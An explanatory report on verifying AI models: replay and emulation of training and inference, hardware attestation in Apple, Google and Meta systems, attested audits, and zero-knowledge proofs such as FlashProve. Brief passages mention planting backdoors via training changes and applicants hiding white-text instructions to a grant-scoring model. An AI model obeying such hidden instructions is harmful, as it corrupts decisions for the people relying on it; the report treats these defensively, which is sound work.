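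Cankaya's emulator runs a complete model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, on ordinary processors. It imitates four types of NVIDIA GPU: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Language models alternate between feed-forward blocks and more complicated attention blocks. The emulator matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward blocks on all four GPUs. For the attention blocks, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

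Exact rounding errors are also evidence about how the developer ran the model. If the developer reports the wrong GPU type or batch size, the emulated result will usually differ from the recorded one. Batch-invariant software removes the evidence about batch size, so a verifier who wants to know how much work a server was doing may prefer that the developer not use it.

Emulation is slow, but random sampling keeps the number of replays small. If a developer misreports 0.1% of its replies, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported reply. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that three modern server processors could do the arithmetic for these checks in a day, and that emulation would multiply the requirement by at least ten. The factor could be much larger. Badash and colleagues' unoptimised simulator took 41 to 53 seconds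 on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. At that speed, the same daily workload would need more than 15,000 such computers, so the estimate of about 30 processors depends on much faster emulation.

The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. It also doesn't cover some of NVIDIA's proprietary routines for short texts, or training, where some common routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a verifier would also need OpenAI's weights.

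Another check takes less computation because it avoids rerunning the whole model. In Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues' *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to every intermediate value behind a reply. The customer picks one number in the output and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. The customer then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, working back to the prompt. The developer can prepare this evidence in milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. But the formal guarantee applies only if the developer substitutes a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. The developer's own previous release might be too similar for the guarantee to apply, and *API-TAIL* almost never detected that substitution at default settings. The customer also learns some of the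 model's internal values.

### How much slack a tolerance leaves

Many schemes accept a replay that comes close enough to the record, which spares the developer the cost of exact reproducibility. For a training segment, Choi and colleagues use the error

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

where W₀ is the set of weights at the start of the segment, W is the recorded set at the end, Ŵ is the replayed set at the end, and the bars denote distance. If the recorded and replayed weights each moved a distance of 10 and ended up 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares the gradients at the replayed and recorded endpoints. In either case, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to excuse.

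Even the smallest workable tolerance can hide mistakes. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, planted five kinds of rounding fault in a small language model's calculations and ran checks meant to find them. Four of the five passed every check in every trial. The model's outputs were in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Results from fault-free software can differ by one such gap, so the checks had to allow it, and none of the planted faults moved a result any further.

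Chen made exact comparison possible for models whose weights are stored as 8-bit whole numbers. The software multiplies these weights by scaling factors, and if every factor is a power of two, the multiplication normally involves no rounding. With this change, two software libraries agreed exactly on all 196 layers tested, up from eight. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48% across three model sizes. All the tests ran on one GPU, and the planted faults were plausible programming mistakes rather than attempts to cheat.

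Jin and colleagues compared deliberate changes with ordinary rounding differences. When replies were computed in bfloat16, the rounding differences were about as large as some of the changes that altered the model's answer, so no threshold could separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers shrank the rounding differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and left a clear gap, and the paper recommends them as the minimum for checking replies. Meeting that minimum would slow the computation significantly, because AI chips get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic.

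Tolerances worked better for training. The weight changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, even in bfloat16. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only some of the possible changes. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances because a developer could make small permitted changes at many steps that add up. Exact matching prevents this, but an honest developer then has to run slower software and explain any mismatch caused by a hardware fault.

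### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A verifier with very little computing power can have two companies run the same job and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out which is wrong without repeating the job. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI models. The team, mostly from Gensyn, built RepOps, the library later used for Open-1B, so that honest companies with different chips would get identical results.

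Suppose two companies train a model for 8,000 steps from the same starting weights and report different final hashes. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps.

1. Both send the referee the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The hashes agree up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th step. The referee finds the first interval of 20 steps at the end of which they disagree.
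3. Both rerun those 20 steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. Both rerun that step and send hashes for each operation in it, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match and the outputs differ.
5. The referee performs that operation and sees which company got it wrong.

Each company repeats 421 steps, or about 5% of the job. The referee performs only one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

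Paying two companies at least doubles the cost, and the software has to be bitwise reproducible. Arun and colleagues report that RepOps adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications and about 60% for training or running a Llama model with a billion parameters on one GPU. On 48 GPUs, Open-1B's training was five to seven times slower than with optimised PyTorch, so the RepOps figures may not apply to large clusters. Anchuri and colleagues describe a similar procedure for a model's replies, where the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

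The referee will identify the right answer as long as at least one company is honest. If both give the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to investigate. The method suits a customer who owns a model and rents computers to train it. It is much less useful for checking a developer with a secret model, because the developer would have to give a second company everything needed to repeat the run.

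### Where the replay takes place

The proposals differ in how much the developer has to reveal:

| Proposal | Who replays, and on what | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier, on hardware that can repeat parts of the run | Training data, code and checkpoints |
| Xia and colleagues | The verifier, on the same type of GPU | The model, plus checkpoints and data for the sampled steps |
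| Jin and colleagues | Protected hardware at the developer's site | The results of the checks |
| Cankaya | The verifier, on ordinary processors | Weights, prompts and settings for the sampled replies |
| Arun and colleagues | Two companies, with a referee for one operation | The whole job, which the verifier specified |

Both sides have to trust the place where the replay happens. The verifier needs to know that the machine performs the calculation, and the developer needs to know that it won't leak the weights. With emulation, the verifier can use any computer, but the developer still has to let that computer load the model. Choi and colleagues suggest a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks. The developer would give the verifier only hashes and load the data and weights inside the cluster. Choi and colleagues leave the details to future work. AFTUNE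 avoids a shared site, but both sides then have to trust the maker of the protected processor.

A replay also can't prove that the committed record is the model's true history. Jin and colleagues write that the existence of commitments "already proves that training occurred", but a developer can also hash invented numbers. Xia and colleagues are more careful and claim only that the steps they checked agree with the record. The unchecked steps could describe training that never happened. Even an accurate record may describe a model the developer never sells, unless the verifier can link the final weights to the replies customers receive.

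For a fine-tuned model, the record starts from an existing base model, whose published hash Jin and colleagues take as their trusted starting point. If the developer trained the base model on a pirated novel, every step of the fine-tuning could replay perfectly without revealing it.

Replaying sampled steps does not detect runs the developer never declared. For example, a state could train a larger model on other chips while inspectors check a permitted run.

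## Remote attestation by hardware

AFTUNE lets a customer check a fine-tuning run on the developer's machines because one part of the processor, the trusted execution environment, is meant to be inaccessible to the developer. But the customer sees only messages sent over the internet, and anyone can claim that a computer contains such an environment. With remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of which software the environment is running, and the customer checks the signature.

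The first trusted execution environments held a single program. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, hold a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated inside another), which has room for a language model. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the computer owner's other software from reading or changing it.

### One attestation, step by step

Meta's Private Processing uses AI models in data centres to summarise WhatsApp messages for users who ask for it, without letting Meta read them. The user's phone checks the server before it sends any messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes the exchange:

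1. When the protected virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes its firmware, the core of its operating system and its start-up files. This hash is the measurement. The start-up files contain the hash of the next layer of software and check it before going on, and so on up to the programs that handle messages.
2. The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it has just generated.
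3. Software in the protected environment creates a new pair of keys for this connection. It hashes the public key, along with a bundle of evidence that includes the nonce.
4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the chip's firmware versions and those hashes. It derives the signing key from a secret fused into that particular chip.
5. The phone checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and then checks that AMD issued the certificate. WhatsApp comes with AMD's root key, where this chain of certificates ends.
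6. The phone confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It also checks that the software's measurements have valid signatures from a log run by Cloudflare, an outside company, and that Meta hasn't withdrawn that version.

The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, a server could present a report from last month, when it was still running the approved software. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in its August 2025 review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, and listed missing "freshness guarantees" among the eight high-severity ones. Meta fixed most of the issues before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*.

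The hash of the public key ties the report to the connection, so the phone can confirm that the machine at the other end is the one the report describes.

The phone checks only the first server in this way. That server makes similar checks on the servers that hold the models. The phone's evidence about the model therefore depends on the first server's software doing those checks properly.

### What the measurement is worth

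A matching measurement shows that the server runs the software whose hash was published. If the developer has published only the hash, outsiders don't know what that software does. It could send a copy of every message to another computer, and the attestation would still pass.

Outsiders can learn more by examining the compiled program, or the source code if a reproducible build links it to the published hash.

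When outsiders can inspect the software, attestation can support a claim that a system doesn't do something. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple says these servers keep no user data after replying, and it left out remote login and general-purpose logging. The hardware runs only approved code, and the attestation covers all of it. If researchers examine that code and find no way for it to keep a message, a matching attestation sent to a phone is good evidence that the server won't keep one, which a signed log can't provide. The evidence still depends on the researchers having read the code correctly and on the chip being secure.

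### What outsiders can inspect in deployed systems

Apple, Google and Meta use attestation to protect personal data that their AI models process. NVIDIA sells GPUs that extend the protected environment beyond the main processor, and both Apple and Meta use them.

| System | Chips | What outsiders can inspect | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own, and since June 2026 also Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google's data centres | Compiled software for every production release, a public log and some source code | The rest of the source code |
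| Google Private AI Compute, at its November 2025 release | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Hashes of the server programs and a summary of an outside review | Most server programs, except to auditors, and the attestations |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Compiled programs (for eligible researchers), withdrawn versions and the identities of approved machines | Models and the standing instructions given to them |
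| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | NVIDIA's own | One part of the driver software | Firmware and hardware design |

Apple offers the most to inspect. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download a release, run it in a virtual machine, and check that the log is consistent. The company offers $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on its servers, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on users' requests. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release, so iPhones may trust a version that outsiders have not yet seen. If that version copied messages, the log would be evidence that Apple had approved it.

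In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company will publish the software used there in the same way and phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

In Google's system, Google itself checks the attestations. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that phones communicate only with servers that can use a certain secret key, and that Google gives servers access to this key after comparing their attestations with its own internal values. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that the reviews took 100 person-days and found strong protection against a rogue employee. However, Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose users' data, which they consider unavoidable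 because Google designs and builds the chips that process the data. The system therefore offers very little to a verifier who distrusts Google. Google has said that later releases will let outside experts inspect the attestations.

Meta keeps the model and its instructions closed, and a reply claim is about both. Researchers who have the compiled programs still can't test the model or read the instructions. The log contains hashes of both, so Meta can't quietly swap in an unlogged model. Meta adds in a footnote that Cloudflare's log isn't a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare more than they would with a log that offers consistency proofs.

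NVIDIA's GPUs attest much as AMD's processors do. Each GPU has a secret key fused in at the factory, and the virtual machine compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Outsiders can't rebuild the firmware behind those values. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source component is the kernel module, which connects the GPU to the operating system. The researchers tested what they could and had to speculate about other parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA.

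### Running a benchmark inside the protected environment

Apple, Google and Meta built their systems to keep personal data private. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use the same hardware to show users that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested. Their design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the protected environment, the developer can have it compressed there. The hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one.
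2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted, after checking the environment's attestation. The software runs the test and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and goes into a transparency log.
3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into a protected environment that serves the public. The software there checks that its hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Each reply comes with an attestation that ties it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

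METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the third stage. If OpenAI had served the model this way, customers could have checked for themselves that they were getting the weights METR tested. They would still have had to trust METR's choice of tests, because the design keeps the questions secret.

The researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the prototype with unprotected alternatives, including an uncompressed copy of the model on an NVIDIA GPU. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

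| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Unprotected GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's abstract is for the unprotected four-core version.) An audit that generated a million tokens would take over six days instead of about 83 minutes. The protection accounts for very little of the extra cost, since it reduced speed by only about 10% on the same number of cores. The protected version also needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the cost, and the rest comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

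The preparation stage can change how a model behaves, as the accuracy column shows. Schnabl and colleagues say that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation when the developer sells the full one. But the signed statement shows only that the compressed model came from the full one, not that the two behave alike. Here their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of the compression. A developer that sells the audited version avoids this problem.

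#### Attestation on GPUs

Protected GPUs should remove most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead of a production version to be as low as fivefold. NVIDIA has since reported that models on its Blackwell GPUs run at up to 98% of their normal speed with protection switched on. This is the manufacturer's own figure and a best case.

The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023, updated August 2025) explains that the extra work arises because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. Software has to encrypt the data and copy it to a shared area, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Blackwell GPUs can avoid this copying by encrypting the connection itself, but only with a compatible processor.

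Large models need several GPUs at once. With the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, one protected virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but the data passing between them is not encrypted. Blackwell also encrypts that traffic, for up to eight GPUs.

### Attested grant decisions

A public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals may want to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the declared model and rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment that signs a record for each proposal.

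The record contains a hash of the file the applicant submitted, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the resulting evaluation. An appeals body could use it to detect whether someone had changed a score afterwards or used the wrong version of the model. This reply claim has a clear use because the applicant has a particular decision to dispute.

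Applicants may hide instructions to the model in a proposal, for instance in white text on a white page. The clean-up software removes hidden content and lists anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the record. It runs outside the protected environment, so the attestation doesn't show that it cleaned the text correctly. An agency that wanted to drop a strong paragraph could most easily do so at this stage, though the applicant's original file would remain as evidence.

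Bicakci claims only that attestation can show that the declared model and rules produced the score. A biased model would produce an equally valid record.

### Tying weights to their training inputs

The same approach can support a claim about how a model was trained without anyone repeating the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers that stores and signs measurements.

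The TPM first measures the machine's software as it starts. The system then records hashes of the training code and data, runs the training, and adds the hash of the finished weights. The resulting certificate links the weights to that code and data. A verifier who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

The certificate is stronger evidence than a signed list of training data, because the measured software records what goes into the run. If the certificate is genuine, an author with access to the certified data could search it for her novel and learn whether that run used it. The prototype covers only fine-tuning, so the certificate provides no evidence about the base model's training.

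A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether any of its texts are harmful. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that training introduced no backdoors, and they later list the detection of poisoned data as unsolved. When they published the work, the prototype ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with public data. It used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies, so a verifier would also have to trust Microsoft. No third party had audited the system.

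### The developer owns the machine

Chip makers developed this technology largely for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want its staff or software to see their data. In an audit, the party being audited may own the computers, so it can open the cases, choose who works in the building and take as long as it likes.

Makers' threat models, which state the attacks a product is meant to resist, largely exclude an owner who tampers with the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks and "basic physical attacks" as in scope for NVIDIA's GPUs, and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Meta notes that AMD also excludes certain kinds of attack, including some that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. In 2025 researchers produced false attestations. The makers answer that they do not promise to stop sophisticated hardware tampering, and that the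 machine's owner has to secure the building. That is reasonable advice for a cloud company, but it does not help a verifier who suspects the owner.

Apple includes sophisticated physical attackers in its threat model. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case and switching on a tamper sensor. Several Apple teams check the servers again on arrival at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also hides which user sent a request, so that an attacker who controls one server can't use it to target a particular person. These measures mainly protect Apple's users from somebody attacking Apple. The outside observer would be the most useful of them to someone who doesn't trust Apple itself.

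Several remedies reduce the reliance on one chip or one owner:

- **Two makers.** For parts of the Google-hosted system that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent vendors. It also keeps an append-only record of every machine in that system.
- **A list of approved machines.** Meta logs the certificates of the AMD chips in its service. This makes it harder for an outsider to use a compromised chip elsewhere to impersonate one of Meta's servers. It restrains Meta less, since Meta decides which chips to list.
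- **Repeating the audit.** Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. The drawback is that the weights and test questions are then in several environments, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

In late 2026 these remedies were only partly in place. Meta's October white paper still describes a system built on Hopper GPUs, with the company evaluating newer hardware that encrypts traffic between GPUs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial production, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

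Attestation is therefore better suited to checking a company that fears getting caught, known as a covert adversary, than to checking a state. The company would probably need help from employees to tamper with its own servers, and they might report it, while a state could do the work in secret.

### Chip makers, old certificates and faulty software

The verifier has to trust the chip's maker even when nobody has tampered with the machine. A maker that certified a false key could make any software appear genuine. Only a few companies make the chips, and rival states have particular reasons to distrust each other's. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks attestations from processors and NVIDIA GPUs together. This saves the verifier work, but the verifier must then trust Intel's checking as well as the hardware.

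Certificates can also go out of date. If somebody finds a flaw in a chip's firmware, the chip can still produce correctly signed reports, so the verifier has to reject the old firmware version. WhatsApp contains a list of minimum firmware versions for this purpose, but a verifier with an old list might accept a chip that it should refuse. For withdrawn software, Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list remains valid for 24 hours. A phone could therefore accept a version that Meta withdrew earlier that day.

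Later discoveries can weaken an attestation that a litigant has kept as evidence. Suppose a report from 2026 names a firmware version, and in 2028 researchers find that the version was insecure all along. The signature will still be valid, but the developer's opponent can argue that the report might be false.

The measurement also describes the software only as it started, so it may stay the same if an attacker exploits a bug while the program is running. Apple reduces this risk by preventing its servers from loading new code after they start. Inspection before launch also helps, and it found 28 issues in Meta's system, but it can miss others.

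As with any hash or signature, even a correct attestation of flawless software doesn't show whether the model behaves well.

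## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model gave a reply

A zero-knowledge proof can support a claim that a particular model gave a reply, without the trusted hardware that attestation requires. The developer sends the proof as a file, and the customer checks it on an ordinary computer. A reply that didn't come from the weights the developer committed to has only a negligible chance of passing, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

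1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. **Translate.** The developer expresses the model's arithmetic as a fixed list of equations, which anyone can inspect.
3. **Prove.** For a given prompt and reply, the developer produces a proof that it knows weights matching the commitment, and intermediate values, that together satisfy every equation.
4. **Check.** The verifier runs a short program on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof.

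Most recent systems use a type of proof called a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof is small and quick to check. "Non-interactive" means the developer can send it as a single file, without a live exchange of questions and answers.

### Why checking can take less work than recomputing

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where the semicolons separate rows:

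A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

A verifier can test this without multiplying A by B, using a shortcut that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calculates:

- B × (3, 5) = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- A × (45, 61) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- C × (3, 5) = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379)

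The last two lines agree, as they must if C is correct. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last line would end in 384. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. When the verifier picks each random number from about two billion values, a wrong matrix has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

For matrices this small, the shortcut is slower, since it takes 12 multiplications and recomputing takes eight. But for two matrices with n rows and n columns, recomputing by the usual method takes n³ multiplications and the shortcut takes 3n². If n is 4,096, recomputing takes about 68.7 billion multiplications and the shortcut takes about 50 million.

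The verifier in this example still needs to see both matrices, and one of them would contain the secret weights. Proof systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists sumcheck, commitments and lookup tables as the three main building blocks of these proofs. Take the top-left entry of C, which is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The formula a(x) = 1 + x gives the first row of A (1 when x is 0, and 2 when x is 1), and b(x) = 5 + 2x gives the first column of B (5 when x is 0, and 7 when x is 1). Multiplying them gives g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x², and the developer's claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 19.

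1. The developer sends g, and the verifier confirms that 5 + 14 = 19.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, and works out that g(10) = 275.
3. The developer reveals a(10) = 11 and b(10) = 25, and proves that both values fit its earlier commitments. The verifier confirms that 11 × 25 = 275.

A developer that claimed the entry was 20 would have to send a different formula, such as 5 + 8x + 2x². That gives 285 when x is 10, so the last step would fail. Two different formulas of this kind can agree for at most two values of x, and the developer can't predict which x the verifier will pick.

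The verifier has seen only one value derived from each row or column, and zero-knowledge systems mask even that. Each round halves the number of terms in a sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To turn the exchange into a single file, the developer computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't choose a convenient number, because changing its earlier messages changes the hash.

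### Why the proofs are expensive to make

Proof systems accept only certain kinds of equation. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, give the example of a program that computes (p² − 4) × (q + 3r) − 2. The developer adds an extra unknown, w, for the intermediate result and writes two equations with one multiplication each:

p × p = w + 4
w × (q + 3r) = output + 2

If p, q and r are 3, 2 and −1, then w is 5 and the output is −7.

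Comparisons are harder to translate into equations than additions and multiplications. The equations use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as hours wrap round on a clock, so no number is larger than another in any useful sense. To prove that one 32-bit number is at least as large as another, the developer usually has to write out the difference bit by bit, which takes 32 extra unknowns and 33 equations. A division, which an ordinary processor does with a single instruction, takes two such comparisons and one more equation, or 67 equations in total.

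Language models perform non-linear steps between matrix multiplications, and these are awkward to prove. For example, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities involves exponentials and division. Most proof systems for large models handle such steps with a table of every valid input and its output. The developer commits to the table and proves that each input-output pair it used appears in it. The computation required grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. Lower precision helps by making the table smaller. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, while one for 8-bit inputs has 256.

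Floating-point arithmetic is harder still, because reproducing its rounding exactly takes many equations per operation. Developers of proof systems usually convert the model to whole numbers first, which changes its behaviour slightly. DeStefano and colleagues instead require each equation to hold only within a stated margin, so a division takes one equation. Their system was the fastest general-purpose one they knew of for numerical work, but it doesn't hide the weights, and the largest language model they tested was GPT-2.

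AI chips are also poorly suited to producing these proofs, because their fast circuits handle low-precision numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. According to Xia and colleagues, provers left those circuits unused until very recently. The developer must account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and committing to so much data takes time. In one hash-based scheme, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a value took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

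### Earlier systems

Researchers first proved the outputs of neural networks with older, slower proof systems, or with methods tailored to one kind of network, such as image classifiers. The field became known as zkML, short for zero-knowledge machine learning. In 2022 Kang and colleagues used Halo2, a newer general-purpose system.

A proof can also cover a model's score on a test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer runs a model on a set of questions and publishes the score with a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. A user who later doubts that the service is running the same model can ask for a proof on a new input and check it against the same commitment. This method addresses the problem that METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol left open, but the proof systems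 available in 2024 were far too slow for a model of that size.

zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass of the model over 2,048 tokens, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A language model normally makes a new pass for each token it writes, so proving a long reply pass by pass would take days. Later systems, including DeepProve, prove a whole reply at once. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, had a commercial motive in mind, since a provider can cut its costs by secretly using a smaller model.

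| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for a pass over 2,048 tokens | One NVIDIA A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one pass | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | Server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

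Differences in hardware, precision and input length make these figures a poor guide to which method is best. The fourth figure is also hard to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that when the company Attestable announced its result in August 2026, it released nothing that would let outsiders rerun the test. The company also didn't name its proof system, so nobody could check whether the proofs were sound.

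### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested the open-source code on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters.

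The developer first computes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once and then one proof for each reply they want to check.

Three choices make the proofs faster:

- **Proving only the experts that ran.** Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its mixture layers, a component called the router sends a token to one of 128 experts (blocks of weights), and a further expert handles every token. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for any token, and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. The proof also shows that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.
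- **Loading the weights in pieces.** The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, far more than an H100 can hold. The software keeps them in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU a few layers at a time.
- **Proving afterwards.** The customer gets the reply immediately, and separate machines produce the proof later. Because the whole text is known by then, they can process all its tokens together and handle many requests in one batch.

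Sun Xiaowen (孙小雯, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the results in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Each test request contained 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve can handle. On one H100, a single proof took about 58 seconds and a batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second for the batch. Batches of 64 were slightly faster, but the project's guide says they are unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

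The figure of 110 tokens a second includes the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply and showed that the committed model gave it the highest score. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, because one pass over the text gives the model's scores at every position. Counting only reply tokens, the speed in that test was 39.1 tokens a second. The tests don't cover genuine replies that include lower-scoring tokens, which occur often because many services choose tokens partly at random.

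Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The verifier needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

Anthropic estimates that generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. Its comparison used vLLM, a popular program for running language models, with an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The ratio was about 72 for the batch of 24 requests and 94 at the heaviest load. Sun adds that the comparison counts only the stage in which a model reads text. A service also uses GPU time to write the reply token by token, which is less efficient, so the ratio for complete replies should be somewhat lower.

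Outsiders could already prove Maverick's outputs with VerInf, an earlier open-source system, but proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. FlashProve's proofs are about 5,000 times smaller. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, says FlashProve proves outputs 5,500 times faster, but this seems to compare FlashProve running a batch of 24 requests on an H100 with a single VerInf run on a DGX Spark, a much less powerful desktop machine. With one request at a time, FlashProve is about 900 times faster, partly because of the better GPU.

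#### The cost of checking 1,000 replies

A customer or regulator doesn't need a proof for every reply. It can choose replies at random after receiving them and ask the developer to prove those. For replies that fill the 1,024-token limit together with their prompts, the costs are:

| Task | One reply | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Proving on one H100, in batches of 24 | 9.3 seconds | 2.6 hours |
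| Sending the proofs | 18.78 MB | 19 GB |
| Checking with 24 threads, one proof after another | 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |

Checking one proof with 24 threads instead of one saves only four seconds. If the computer has enough memory to check 24 proofs at once, with one thread each, it could finish all 1,000 in about 15 minutes.

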